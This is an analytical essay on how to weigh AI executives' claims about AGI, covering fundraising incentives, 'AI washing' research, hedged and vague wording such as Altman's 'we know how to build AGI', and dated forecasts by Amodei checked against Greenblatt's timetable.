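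By late 2026, dramatic language was clearly hurting AI executives politically. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) reported in October that lawmakers and White House advisers had come to see AI leaders as a monumental political liability, and advised chief executives to "do less". Senator Bernie Moreno had written to Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing commentary", and other lawmakers objected that executives switched between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in one appearance. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. In a recent poll, a majority of Americans saw AI as bad for society, and Senator Chris Murphy wanted Democrats to campaign against the industry's political spending and its data centres.

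In late 2026, executives therefore had more to lose by saying AGI was near than they did in January 2025. Other things equal, that makes the later statements slightly better evidence, because executives with nothing new to report had more reason to keep quiet. The difference is hard to measure, and the money at stake had also grown.

### Bold statements and funding rounds

Sceptics often observe that executives make bold statements when their companies need money or staff, and supporting examples are easy to list. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes the first three statements below.

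| Date | Statement | Financing or hiring nearby |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei: AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner could come "as early as 2026" | Amazon invests another $4 billion in Anthropic in November |
| January 2025 | Altman: OpenAI is "confident we know how to build AGI" | OpenAI announces the $500 billion Stargate data-centre plan the same month and a $40 billion funding round in March |
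| January 2025 | Hassabis: human-level AI is "probably three to five years away" | None, since Google funds DeepMind itself |
| July 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta: superintelligence is "now in sight" | Meta is hiring researchers for a new superintelligence laboratory |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei calls for outside oversight and a slower pace | Anthropic goes public ten weeks later |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei proposes that government be able to block training and releases | Anthropic went public eleven days earlier |

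AI companies have raised record sums. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that OpenAI raised the largest single funding round of any private technology start-up, and the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic's offering on 19 November was the largest on record, at about $81 billion.

The coincidence is still weak evidence, because the companies raise money almost continuously. Suppose a company announces four financings a year at even intervals, and a sceptic counts any statement made within six weeks before or after one as suspicious. The four 12-week windows cover 48 of the year's 52 weeks, so about 92% of statements made on random days would count as suspicious.

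Even an honest company's statements would cluster somewhat around its funding rounds, because unexpectedly good internal test results give executives something to talk about and investors a reason to buy. Hassabis gave a date similar to his competitors' without a round to promote, so fundraising can't be the only explanation for short forecasts. DeepMind could still gain from a short forecast, because it competes for the same researchers and its parent company has a share price.

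The last two entries are harder still to interpret. Amodei asked for limits on his own industry on September 12. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development the same day. Curi found regulators unsure whether the companies publish important news at weekends to correct damaging stories before their public offerings or just out of inexperience.

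Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI promises and venture capital sustain each other. In this account, the promises are about a future so distant that nobody can refute them, so they attract investment for longer than ordinary hype would. The argument is theoretical, and Belsunces Gonçalves does not compare the timing of statements with the timing of funding rounds. To show that fundraising changes what executives say, a researcher would have to compare how they talk just before selling shares with how they talk at other times. One economist has done this for firms outside the technology industry.

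### Studies of "AI washing"

Companies engage in AI washing when they exaggerate their investment in AI or what it can do, and the rewards can be absurd. *Allbirds' 600% stock surge says a lot* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes how shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose by 600% after it announced a vague plan in April 2026 to move into AI.

*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared 721 US public companies' statements about AI with the makeup of their workforces, using 20,135 quarterly observations from 2016 to mid-2024. Li measured "AI talk" from executives' prepared remarks on quarterly earnings calls with investors, using a language model to keep only remarks about the company's own AI work. "AI walk" was the share of employees in AI jobs, according to their online résumés.

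Companies that talked more about AI tended to employ more AI staff than other companies. Before 2019, a company that talked about AI more than it usually did also went on to build up its AI staff over the next two years, but later increases in talk weren't followed by such growth.

Li also tested whether pay mattered by comparing companies whose chief executives' wealth depended most on the share price with those where it depended least. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI talk rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more in the first group than in the second, while AI staffing rose by less than 0.1 standard deviations more.

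A later conference poster from the same project gives the test that bears most directly on fundraising. When an earnings call fell within a week of an upcoming sale of new shares, Li found, executives sharply increased their AI talk without any matching increase in AI staff. The market rewarded the talk about seven times more than at other times. The poster also reports how the market treated talk and staffing in general, for an increase of one standard deviation in each:

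| | AI talk | AI staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Share return over three days | +0.2% | no effect |
| Return within a year | falls to −1.9% | +9.3% |
| Later AI patents | does not predict them | strongly predicts them |

Investors at first paid for claims about AI and later corrected the mistake, a sequence that other studies have also found. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, a conference paper with its own measure of exaggeration, reports that for about three quarters, investors overvalued firms that exaggerated. Chang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Signal or the Noise?*, followed 16,713 US start-ups outside the AI industry from 2010 to 2024. Those that made claims about AI raised money more successfully but were less likely to reach a successful exit, such as a sale or a stock-market listing. Weak start-ups may be more likely to mention AI, so the study does not show that the claims harmed them,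 but it suggests that investors gave the claims too much credit.

Pressure from rivals seems to increase exaggeration. Ju ranked companies against their peers by how much they said about AI and by how many AI-skilled people they employed, and took the difference between the two ranks. A positive difference meant a company was saying more than it was doing ("washing"), and a negative one meant it was saying less ("hushing"). In theory, strong competition could lead to either, because it gives firms more to gain from impressing investors but also more to lose from informing rivals. In the data, it increased washing. A rise of one standard deviation in competitors' research spending, relative to the firm's own, raised the measure by 14.9% of a standard deviation. The effect was stronger among both leaders and laggards in AI investment than among firms in the middle.

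Where a company speaks also matters. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes firms that are cautious in their annual reports, where false statements can bring legal penalties, but make bold claims in promotional videos and on social media. AI disclosure in US annual reports does partly reflect substance. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024) summarises research in which companies with more AI-skilled employees were more likely to mention AI. This is compatible with Li's results. Public statements can help an outsider tell which companies are serious about AI without revealing whether one of them has just made progress.

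Nobody doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic employ AI researchers, so the question that matters for AI laboratories is how much they exaggerate. Neither study measures this, because Li excluded technology companies and Chang and colleagues excluded AI start-ups. The studies do show that executives talk up AI when they are about to sell shares or when their wealth depends on the share price. The heads of AI companies probably do the same.

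### Warnings as marketing

When a company warns that its product might escape human control, it also implies that the product is extremely powerful, so the warning can serve as an advertisement. Investors may notice the claim of power more than the danger. Critics add that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from the faults of products already on sale.

A second accusation is that the companies want rules that only they can afford. On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his argument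 that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they have a single family of models, but that companies with many small custom models could not. A $20 million audit, for example, would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, but twice the revenue of a start-up with $10 million.

Sacks also thinks the danger is overblown. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that "this is becoming a panic". But people who want strict rules share some of his suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

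In September Sacks had proposed a simple test of sincerity, telling the laboratories to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But a company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one, which is why Amodei argues that the law has to bind everyone. Anthropic has done a little of what Sacks asked, postponing the initial training of its next model by six weeks, according to Amodei.

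Many people who give the same warnings have no product to sell. *Against racing to AGI* names Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, all prominent university researchers. Their agreement supports the view that advanced AI could be dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence about any company's unreleased models, which most academics have not seen. The employees who signed the July letter have better access to the evidence, but many presumably own shares.

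Defenders of the companies also argue that if frightening people were good business, more technology firms would do it. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, said he had never worried about the technology. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. This argument has weakened, since Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, now says that "there is no path forward without regulation". It was never decisive, because Amazon and Microsoft had other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors that AI would transform the world.

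Warnings that executives gave before they had much to gain are better evidence of sincerity. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The companies have not always welcomed regulation, either. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill with binding safety rules for large models. However, a company seeking regulatory capture might also oppose any rules it had not written.

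An executive's warning about AI is weak evidence about the latest internal model, even if it is sincere. Someone who has feared superhuman AI since 2015 would issue it whatever that model could do, and so would someone who wants rules that hurt competitors.

### Bias without lying

People who thought AGI was impossible, or a century away, did not found companies to build it. Suppose 1,000 researchers make forecasts spread evenly between ten years too early and ten years too late, and only those who are at least five years too early start companies. The 250 founders will be 7.5 years too early on average, even though none of them lied and the average of all 1,000 forecasts is correct. The founders then hire and raise money from people who find their forecasts convincing.

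This kind of selection makes executives' predicted dates for AGI too early by a roughly constant amount, so an outsider can still learn something when an executive changes their prediction.

People also come to believe claims they profit from. Ju draws on the psychology of self-justification, in which people who have acted against their own standards change their beliefs to relieve the discomfort. A manager who has overstated a company's AI may decide that doing so was good strategy, because it will attract the capital the company can use to make the claim true. An AI executive can reason the same way about a forecast of AGI, and may be partly right. Sarma and colleagues compare such forecasts to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The chip industry used it as a timetable, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling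 prophecy".

Even people with nothing to sell misjudge how much AI helps them in their own work. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which METR had experienced software developers do some tasks with early-2025 AI tools and some without. The developers were 19% slower with the tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Current tools are far better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is still a reason to doubt any sincere report, from a chief executive or anyone else, about how much AI is speeding up the speaker's own company.

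Laboratories also share social networks, as Sarma and colleagues point out. An executive surrounded by optimists at work will find more of them at rival companies, and can mistake their agreement for confirmation.

An outsider can sometimes tell deliberate exaggeration from sincere optimism by comparing an executive's statements. Someone who exaggerates on purpose should make bolder claims in interviews than in legal filings, and fewer such claims once the shares are sold, whereas a sincere optimist's claims should stay much the same. Amodei published his second call for limits eleven days after Anthropic's offering, which fits sincerity slightly better, although a listed company still has reason to protect its share price.

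## Vague and hedged claims, such as "we know how to build AGI"

Executives can sound impressive without promising much by using words that have no agreed meaning or by hedging. A claim is vague if even someone with full access to the company couldn't say whether it was true, because nobody has settled what would make it true. A hedge is a word or clause, such as "may" or "could", that weakens a commitment. "The model may pass the bar exam by June" is hedged but clear, since anyone can check in June whether it passed.

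A claim can also be vague without any hedge. In December 2026, Altman said that OpenAI's next models will be smarter than anything else people know to exist in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). "Will be" is firm, but no test exists for being the smartest known thing in the universe.

A listener can estimate a probability for a hedged claim, and can check over many forecasts how often the things a speaker says "may" happen do happen. A vague claim has no probability until someone defines its terms. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a broad message is still informative because the listener knows which range of states it covers. Listeners who hear "AGI" don't know what range the speaker means, and tend to fill in their own.

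### Altman's sentence, phrase by phrase

In *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog in early January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Readers interpreted this differently. Time reported that the AI commentator Gary Marcus disputed that AGI was "basically a solved problem". In *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, Al-Sibai took Altman to mean that the company had a roadmap but had not yet built AGI. Within two weeks, some of OpenAI's admirers believed it had built AGI, though excited posts by its staff persuaded them more than Altman's essay did.

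The word "confident" is a hedge, even though it sounds like a boast. "We know how to build AGI" would be a claim of fact, but "we are confident we know" is a claim about the speaker's state of mind, which can be genuine even if the belief is wrong. It is also unclear who "we" are. Less than two weeks later, Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, wrote that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*). The most informative word may be "now", because it implies that the company's leaders had been less sure before and had seen something that changed their minds.

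"Know how to build" can mean that a project is ready to carry out, or only that its principle is sound. An engineer might say it of a bridge that has drawings, a budget and a completion date, and a physicist might say it of a fusion power station when much of the engineering remains. The phrase suggests that OpenAI had no finished system, since people who have built something usually say so. Elsewhere in the post, Altman wrote "as we get closer to AGI" and "it's still so early", and said he expected more twists and turns.

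OpenAI had used several definitions of AGI, so "as we have traditionally understood it" does not make the claim's meaning clear. The company's 2018 charter describes highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. That definition became public in December 2024. Willison (2026) presents both definitions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Altman had also once called AGI "magic intelligence in the sky", as Al-Sibai recalls.

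In "Three Observations", posted five weeks after "Reflections", Altman (2025) called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. This definition is less demanding than the charter's, because a system could match people in many fields without outperforming them at most paid work.

In March 2025 Altman went further, saying in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that the term had become "almost completely devalued". He said that some people use it to mean a share of the economy's value, while others mean a system that is general-purpose, makes no silly mistakes, or can improve itself, and that by many people's definitions AGI would already be here. When the interviewer, Ben Thompson, said he would count a great autonomous coding agent as AGI, Altman jokingly asked whether OpenAI would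 get a gold star for its wall.

### What OpenAI could have had

In early January 2025, OpenAI's strongest released reasoning model was o1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. The company had announced a more capable successor, o3, but was still testing it, and had not yet released Operator, its first agent that could use a web browser by itself.

The table lists five possible meanings of Altman's sentence. The last column gives remarks by Altman and Brown that Nolan, Stratechery and Time reported.

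| Possible meaning | What OpenAI would have had | What Altman or Brown said |
|---|---|---|
| A finished system | AGI, kept inside the company | Altman, 20 January 2025: "nor have we built it" |
| A nearly finished system | A model that needed only a little more training | Altman, March 2025: "no one's doing" agentic coding "for real yet", because of a "model problem" |
| A complete recipe | A plan with no scientific gaps, short only of chips and time | Brown, January 2025: "plenty of unsolved research problems remain" |
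| Faith in one method | Signs that reasoning models keep improving as their training grows | Brown, January 2025: o1 "represents a new scaling paradigm" |
| A low bar | Models like o1, and a modest definition of AGI | Altman, December 2024: AGI will come sooner than most people think and "matter much less" |

The explanation that best fits "we know how to build AGI" is faith in one method, perhaps combined with a low bar for what counts as AGI. When Stratechery asked Altman in March why AI had not yet made scientific breakthroughs, he said that the models "just aren't smart enough yet", but that OpenAI was "on the path" and needed to "keep doing our thing". In *Three Observations*, he wrote that a developer could apparently spend arbitrary amounts of money on AI and get continuous, predictable gains. A year later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was firmer, saying in Big Technology's *OpenAI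 President Greg Brockman* that the debate about how far text models could go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI".

In early 2026, Altman told Forbes that reaching AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", as quoted in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. If OpenAI still needed those breakthroughs a year after "Reflections", it probably did not have a complete recipe for AGI when he wrote it.

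"We know how to build AGI" was therefore probably a prediction that a trend would continue. OpenAI's leaders had seen more of that trend than outsiders had, so their prediction deserved some weight. But anyone who had compared o1 with earlier models, or read the results OpenAI published for o3, had seen part of it too. The statement gave outsiders little reason to think the company was hiding something much stronger.

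### The forecast about agents

In the next sentence of "Reflections", Altman wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. This forecast is hedged and vague because "may" commits him to nothing, he put "join the workforce" in quotation marks himself, and he did not say how much change would be material.

OpenAI released Operator later in January and a coding agent, Codex, in May. In June, Altman wrote in his post *The Gentle Singularity* that 2025 "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". He had dropped the "may", but he had also changed the claim, since an agent can do real cognitive work without changing any company's output. In METR's experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI than without it.

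Many programmers adopted coding agents in the second half of the year, so agents did join the workforce in at least one profession. Whether they materially changed companies' output in 2025 depends on what "materially" means. The forecast would not have been false even if no company had used an agent all year, because Altman had said only that agents might do these things.

### The retreat of 20 January

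In mid-January 2025 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen suggested that OpenAI might have "broken out". On this theory, the company's reasoning models were producing training data for better ones, and a successor such as o4 or o5 would be able to automate AI research. Rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. On 20 January Altman replied on X that the hype was "out of control again" and that "we are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it". Nolan reports that Altman promised some "cool stuff" but told followers to cut their expectations "100x".

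The denial was more specific than the claim to know how to build AGI. If OpenAI had already built AGI by any ordinary definition, many employees could have recognised "nor have we built it" as a lie. Followers could check the part about deployment after a month. But a company that was hiding AGI would probably deny it too.

Suppose that Altman would deny such a rumour 90% of the time if it were false and 50% of the time if it were true. The denial is then 1.8 times as likely if the rumour is false. That makes it stronger evidence than the earlier example's "we are close", which had a likelihood ratio of 1.125. How much it should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before:

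| Belief in the rumour before the denial | After the denial |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 2% | 1.1% |

People who had taken the rumour seriously learned something from the denial, but those who had given it a 2% chance learned almost nothing. The denial also did not help anyone judge how far OpenAI was from AGI, since a company can know how to build something it has not built. Altman did not address Branwen's more specific idea that reasoning models were generating training data for their successors. Brown came closer when he wrote that OpenAI was still early in scaling up its reasoning models and had not achieved superintelligence.

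Altman's "100x" shows that a number can be vague too. He evidently meant only that people should expect much less. A follower who expected AGI in one month might take it to mean 100 months, or more than eight years. But the same month he used the figure, Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would "probably" arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

### How people read "likely" and "may"

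People can interpret the same hedge differently even when the claim it qualifies is clear. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent described a 1951 intelligence estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

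Publishing a definition of each word does not solve the problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%, "likely" for one above 66% and "unlikely" for one below 33%. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people what probabilities the words conveyed in sentences from the panel's reports. Their answers were consistently closer to 50% than the scientists had intended. The answers also differed widely and were related to people's politics and views on climate change. Budescu and colleagues found the same shift towards 50% in a 2014 study with 25 samples of people in 24 countries.

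People interpret probability words more accurately when the numbers appear beside them. *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested 924 people on the scale that US intelligence agencies use. Participants' interpretations matched the official meanings 32% of the time without any guide, and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after each word. Official scales also differ from one another. A 60% chance counts as "likely" on the agencies' scale, where the word means 55% to 80%, but not on the scale used by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel.

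AI executives publish no such scale. If the climate results carry over, someone who already expects AGI soon will tend to read an executive's "likely" as a higher probability than a sceptic will. "May" is even vaguer, because it is true of anything possible. In *Can > Will* (2013), Teigen and Filkuková found that speakers use "can" for the most extreme outcomes, but that people still think those outcomes are probable.

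Outsiders can compare the hedges within one text even if they don't know what probability the speaker attaches to each. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that 2026 "will likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He was presumably surer about the insights. But forecasters are usually less certain about later years, and OpenAI was better known for language models than for robots, so the difference in wording revealed little about its unreleased work.

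### When a hedge carries information

A hedge is most informative when a speaker adds it to or drops it from a claim they repeat in the same setting. This is why Amodei's switches between "could" and "will" are worth attention. Suppose an executive tells investors every quarter that the company will have an automated researcher by 2028. Suppose also that the executive says "may" instead of "will" in 10% of quarters when the project is on schedule, and in 60% when it is slipping. An outsider who thought there was a 20% chance of slippage and then heard "may" should raise that estimate to 60%.

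"May" is much weaker evidence of a delay when the speaker hedges by habit. If another executive says "may" 90% of the time when the project is on schedule and 99% of the time when it is slipping, the word raises the probability of a delay from 20% to only about 22%. A plain "will" from this executive is more informative, because it is ten times as likely when the project is on schedule as when it is slipping.

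A hedge that lawyers always insert is not evidence about the project. US securities law protects many of a listed company's forecasts from lawsuits if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany them, so companies include such warnings in good years and bad. Anthropic's executives may hedge more now that its shares trade publicly, even if their expectations have not changed.

For years OpenAI had an unusual legal reason to be careful with the word "AGI". Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved AGI, and Time reported that whether it had done so was at the "reasonable discretion" of OpenAI's board. A casual claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could therefore have become evidence in a dispute worth billions of dollars. In a footnote to *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that he did not intend his use of the term to alter or interpret the definitions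 in the Microsoft agreement, a disclaimer that told readers something about the contract but nothing about the models.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* points out that they published neither a clear definition nor the panel's criteria. The arrangement lasted until April 2026, when the companies made their revenue sharing independent of OpenAI's technological progress. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

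OpenAI's language became bolder afterwards. At a briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term that OpenAI could now use freely. Astra was stronger than its predecessors, but the legal risk had also gone, so outsiders can't tell how much of the boldness was due to the model. The term also remained vague after the contract ended, with Brockman still describing AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing".

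The contract had never restrained Altman completely. While it was still in force, he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, according to techyes, he told the magazine that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". The added hedge is worth taking seriously because the speaker, publication and subject were the same. OpenAI's models almost certainly did not become much weaker in those few days, so the hedge shows how loosely he had first used the term "AGI".

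Altman's other remarks about AGI don't form a clear trend either. He has suggested that it might already have "whooshed by", as Windows Central reported. In February 2026 he told an audience in New Delhi that it felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026). Both remarks can be true only if he meant different things by "AGI", so an outsider who used them to track OpenAI's progress would mostly be tracking changes in his definition.

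## Forecasts with dates, such as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter"

A forecast with a date can be publicly proven wrong, unlike a statement such as "we know how to build AGI." But the date only helps if the speaker defines what is supposed to arrive and indicates how likely it is. Anthropic has come closer to doing both than its competitors. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote in November 2025 that he knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI.

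### From "could" to "expect"

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though it could also take much longer. He defines powerful AI as a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners, can do anything a person can do remotely with a computer, and can work by itself for days or weeks. Its developer must also be able to run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

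In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for national AI policy. In the submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the announcement on its website, the company made a firmer forecast with a narrower range, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited this forecast to Amodei's essay, although Amodei had written nothing so definite.

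"Could emerge as soon as" gives only the earliest plausible date, and someone who saw a 10% chance of it could honestly use the phrase. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%. Greenblatt, who noticed the discrepancy, assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. The submission also said, more boldly, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt thought this implied a probability of perhaps 80%.

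Amodei (2026) went back to the weaker wording in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but might be considerably further out, and he asked readers to suppose that a country of 50 million geniuses appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Country of geniuses in a data center*, covered the essay for Fortune under a headline that dropped the "suppose" and stated that every AI cluster "will have" the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

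Soon afterwards, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel got Amodei to state probabilities. Amodei put the chance of powerful AI within ten years at 90%. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would arrive in one to two years, or maybe one to three. He recalled forecasting it for "2026, maybe 2027" in the 2024 essay, but he too left out the essay's "could". He said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

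Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if the date was so near. Amodei answered that companies have to order data centres a year or two ahead, and that a company that bought $1 trillion of computing a year but earned only $800 billion would go bankrupt. His main uncertainty was how quickly revenue would follow the technology, but he also asked what would happen if the "country of geniuses" arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. Anthropic's purchases fit a 50/50 hunch about the date better than a firm expectation.

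By June the forecast had become conditional. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was "likely" if AI's scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more computing power, held for "a year or two longer". That points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The midpoint of this range is about 11 months later than the midpoint of the range Anthropic had published on its website 15 months earlier. The slip from the submission's forecast can't be measured this way, because "as soon as" gives only an earliest date.

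In the autumn, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain" and proposed speed limits on development. Such limits would make the original forecast harder to judge, because if companies slow down and powerful AI arrives late, Amodei may still have been right about what was technically possible.

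### Greenblatt's test

Greenblatt tried to pin the forecast down. He reasoned that AI as capable as Amodei describes should be able to do all or nearly all of the work in three areas:

- AI research, at least as fast as people would do it
- the remote part of scientific research and development, at any one company in most relevant fields
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

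He would count the forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously could not do any of this by the start of July 2027. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

A company could fulfil the forecast with an unreleased model, and outsiders might find out late, although Greenblatt expected strong public evidence to follow soon. Amodei seemed to agree, telling Patel that if a country of geniuses existed, "everyone in Washington would know it", and that "we don't have that now".

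Waiting until July 2027 for an answer is unsatisfactory, and Anthropic had published few forecasts for the months before. Greenblatt therefore worked out what would have to happen on the way. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. By his estimate, the real world in October 2025 had reached the scenario's June 2025, which was 27 months before powerful AI appeared in the story. For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, those 27 months had to fit into 17. The result was this timetable for AI's work inside a leading company:

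| Date | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | usually complete tasks that take an engineer a day; make research engineers 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | usually complete two-week tasks; make engineers almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | usually complete tasks of many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks; make engineers about 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | do all or nearly all research engineering |
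| February 2027 | do all or nearly all AI research |
| March 2027 | meet the definition of powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look like the March 2026 row. His main reason was METR's data on the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. If the trend in task length continued, AI at the end of 2026 would complete about half of 16-hour tasks and about 80% of three-hour tasks. He also expected the last few skills needed for full automation to take longer than the rest, and thought more than a year might pass between automating engineering and reaching powerful AI.

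Progress turned out faster than that. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI reached three hours at 80% reliability in April 2026, about eight months early. Greenblatt had expected AI companies to have annualised revenue of around $100 billion by May 2027, and by Todd's count OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached it by July 2026. Anthropic's central estimate was that AI was speeding up research inside the company by slightly less than a factor of two in August 2026. Greenblatt had estimated that making engineers ten times faster would speed up AI progress by only about 70%. If the two figures measure the same thing, which is uncertain, Anthropic in August was well past his forecast for December.

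The timetable still looks too fast. In October Todd thought AI was on course to complete tasks of about six hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year, far short of completing 90% of tasks that take weeks. METR's measurements may not cover the best internal models, so the companies could be closer to the timetable than the public record shows. But Amodei's November essay proposed speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which implies that it had not happened by then.

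AI systems also partly meet the definition of powerful AI. Amodei's examples included proving unsolved theorems, and according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. In September it also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, although formal validation could take several years. These results don't show that the same systems could do most remote jobs. Greenblatt had said that even if AI kept to the timetable through June 2026, he would put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at only about 15%. An outsider who trusts his reasoning should therefore think the forecast more likely than it looked in 2025, but still unlikely to come true on time.

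### "90 percent of the code"

In March 2025, Amodei made a forecast with a much shorter deadline at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He said AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant. Even if he meant only Anthropic's, the forecast is a useful case because the company could count how much of its code AI wrote.

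The six months ended in September 2025, when Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He said people thought his forecast had failed because the company had not fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. Journalists reported that answer, but when Benioff asked whether the model was really writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied, "On many teams", "not uniformly".

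Greenblatt looked into the claim, partly by talking to Anthropic employees. He concluded in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that staff merged into the company's shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. "On many teams" is compatible with a company-wide average of 50%. If those teams produced a quarter of the code, the others would need to average only 37% for the company to reach 50%.

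The share of code written by AI depends on what counts as code. Greenblatt thought it was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if the count includes small scripts that engineers have AI write and then use only once. Amodei may have meant something like this, but most people who hear "90 percent of the code" think of the code in a company's products, and he did not say he meant anything else.

Greenblatt also estimated how wrong the forecast was. "Three to six months" suggests that Amodei thought success within six months was about 65% likely and failure about 35%. Greenblatt expected AI to need 9 to 15 months, or until some time between December 2025 and June 2026. He reckoned that he would have beaten Amodei by slightly more than one bit, meaning he would have given what happened a little over twice the probability that Amodei did. The error was real but modest, and Greenblatt was more troubled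 that Amodei had called the forecast true.

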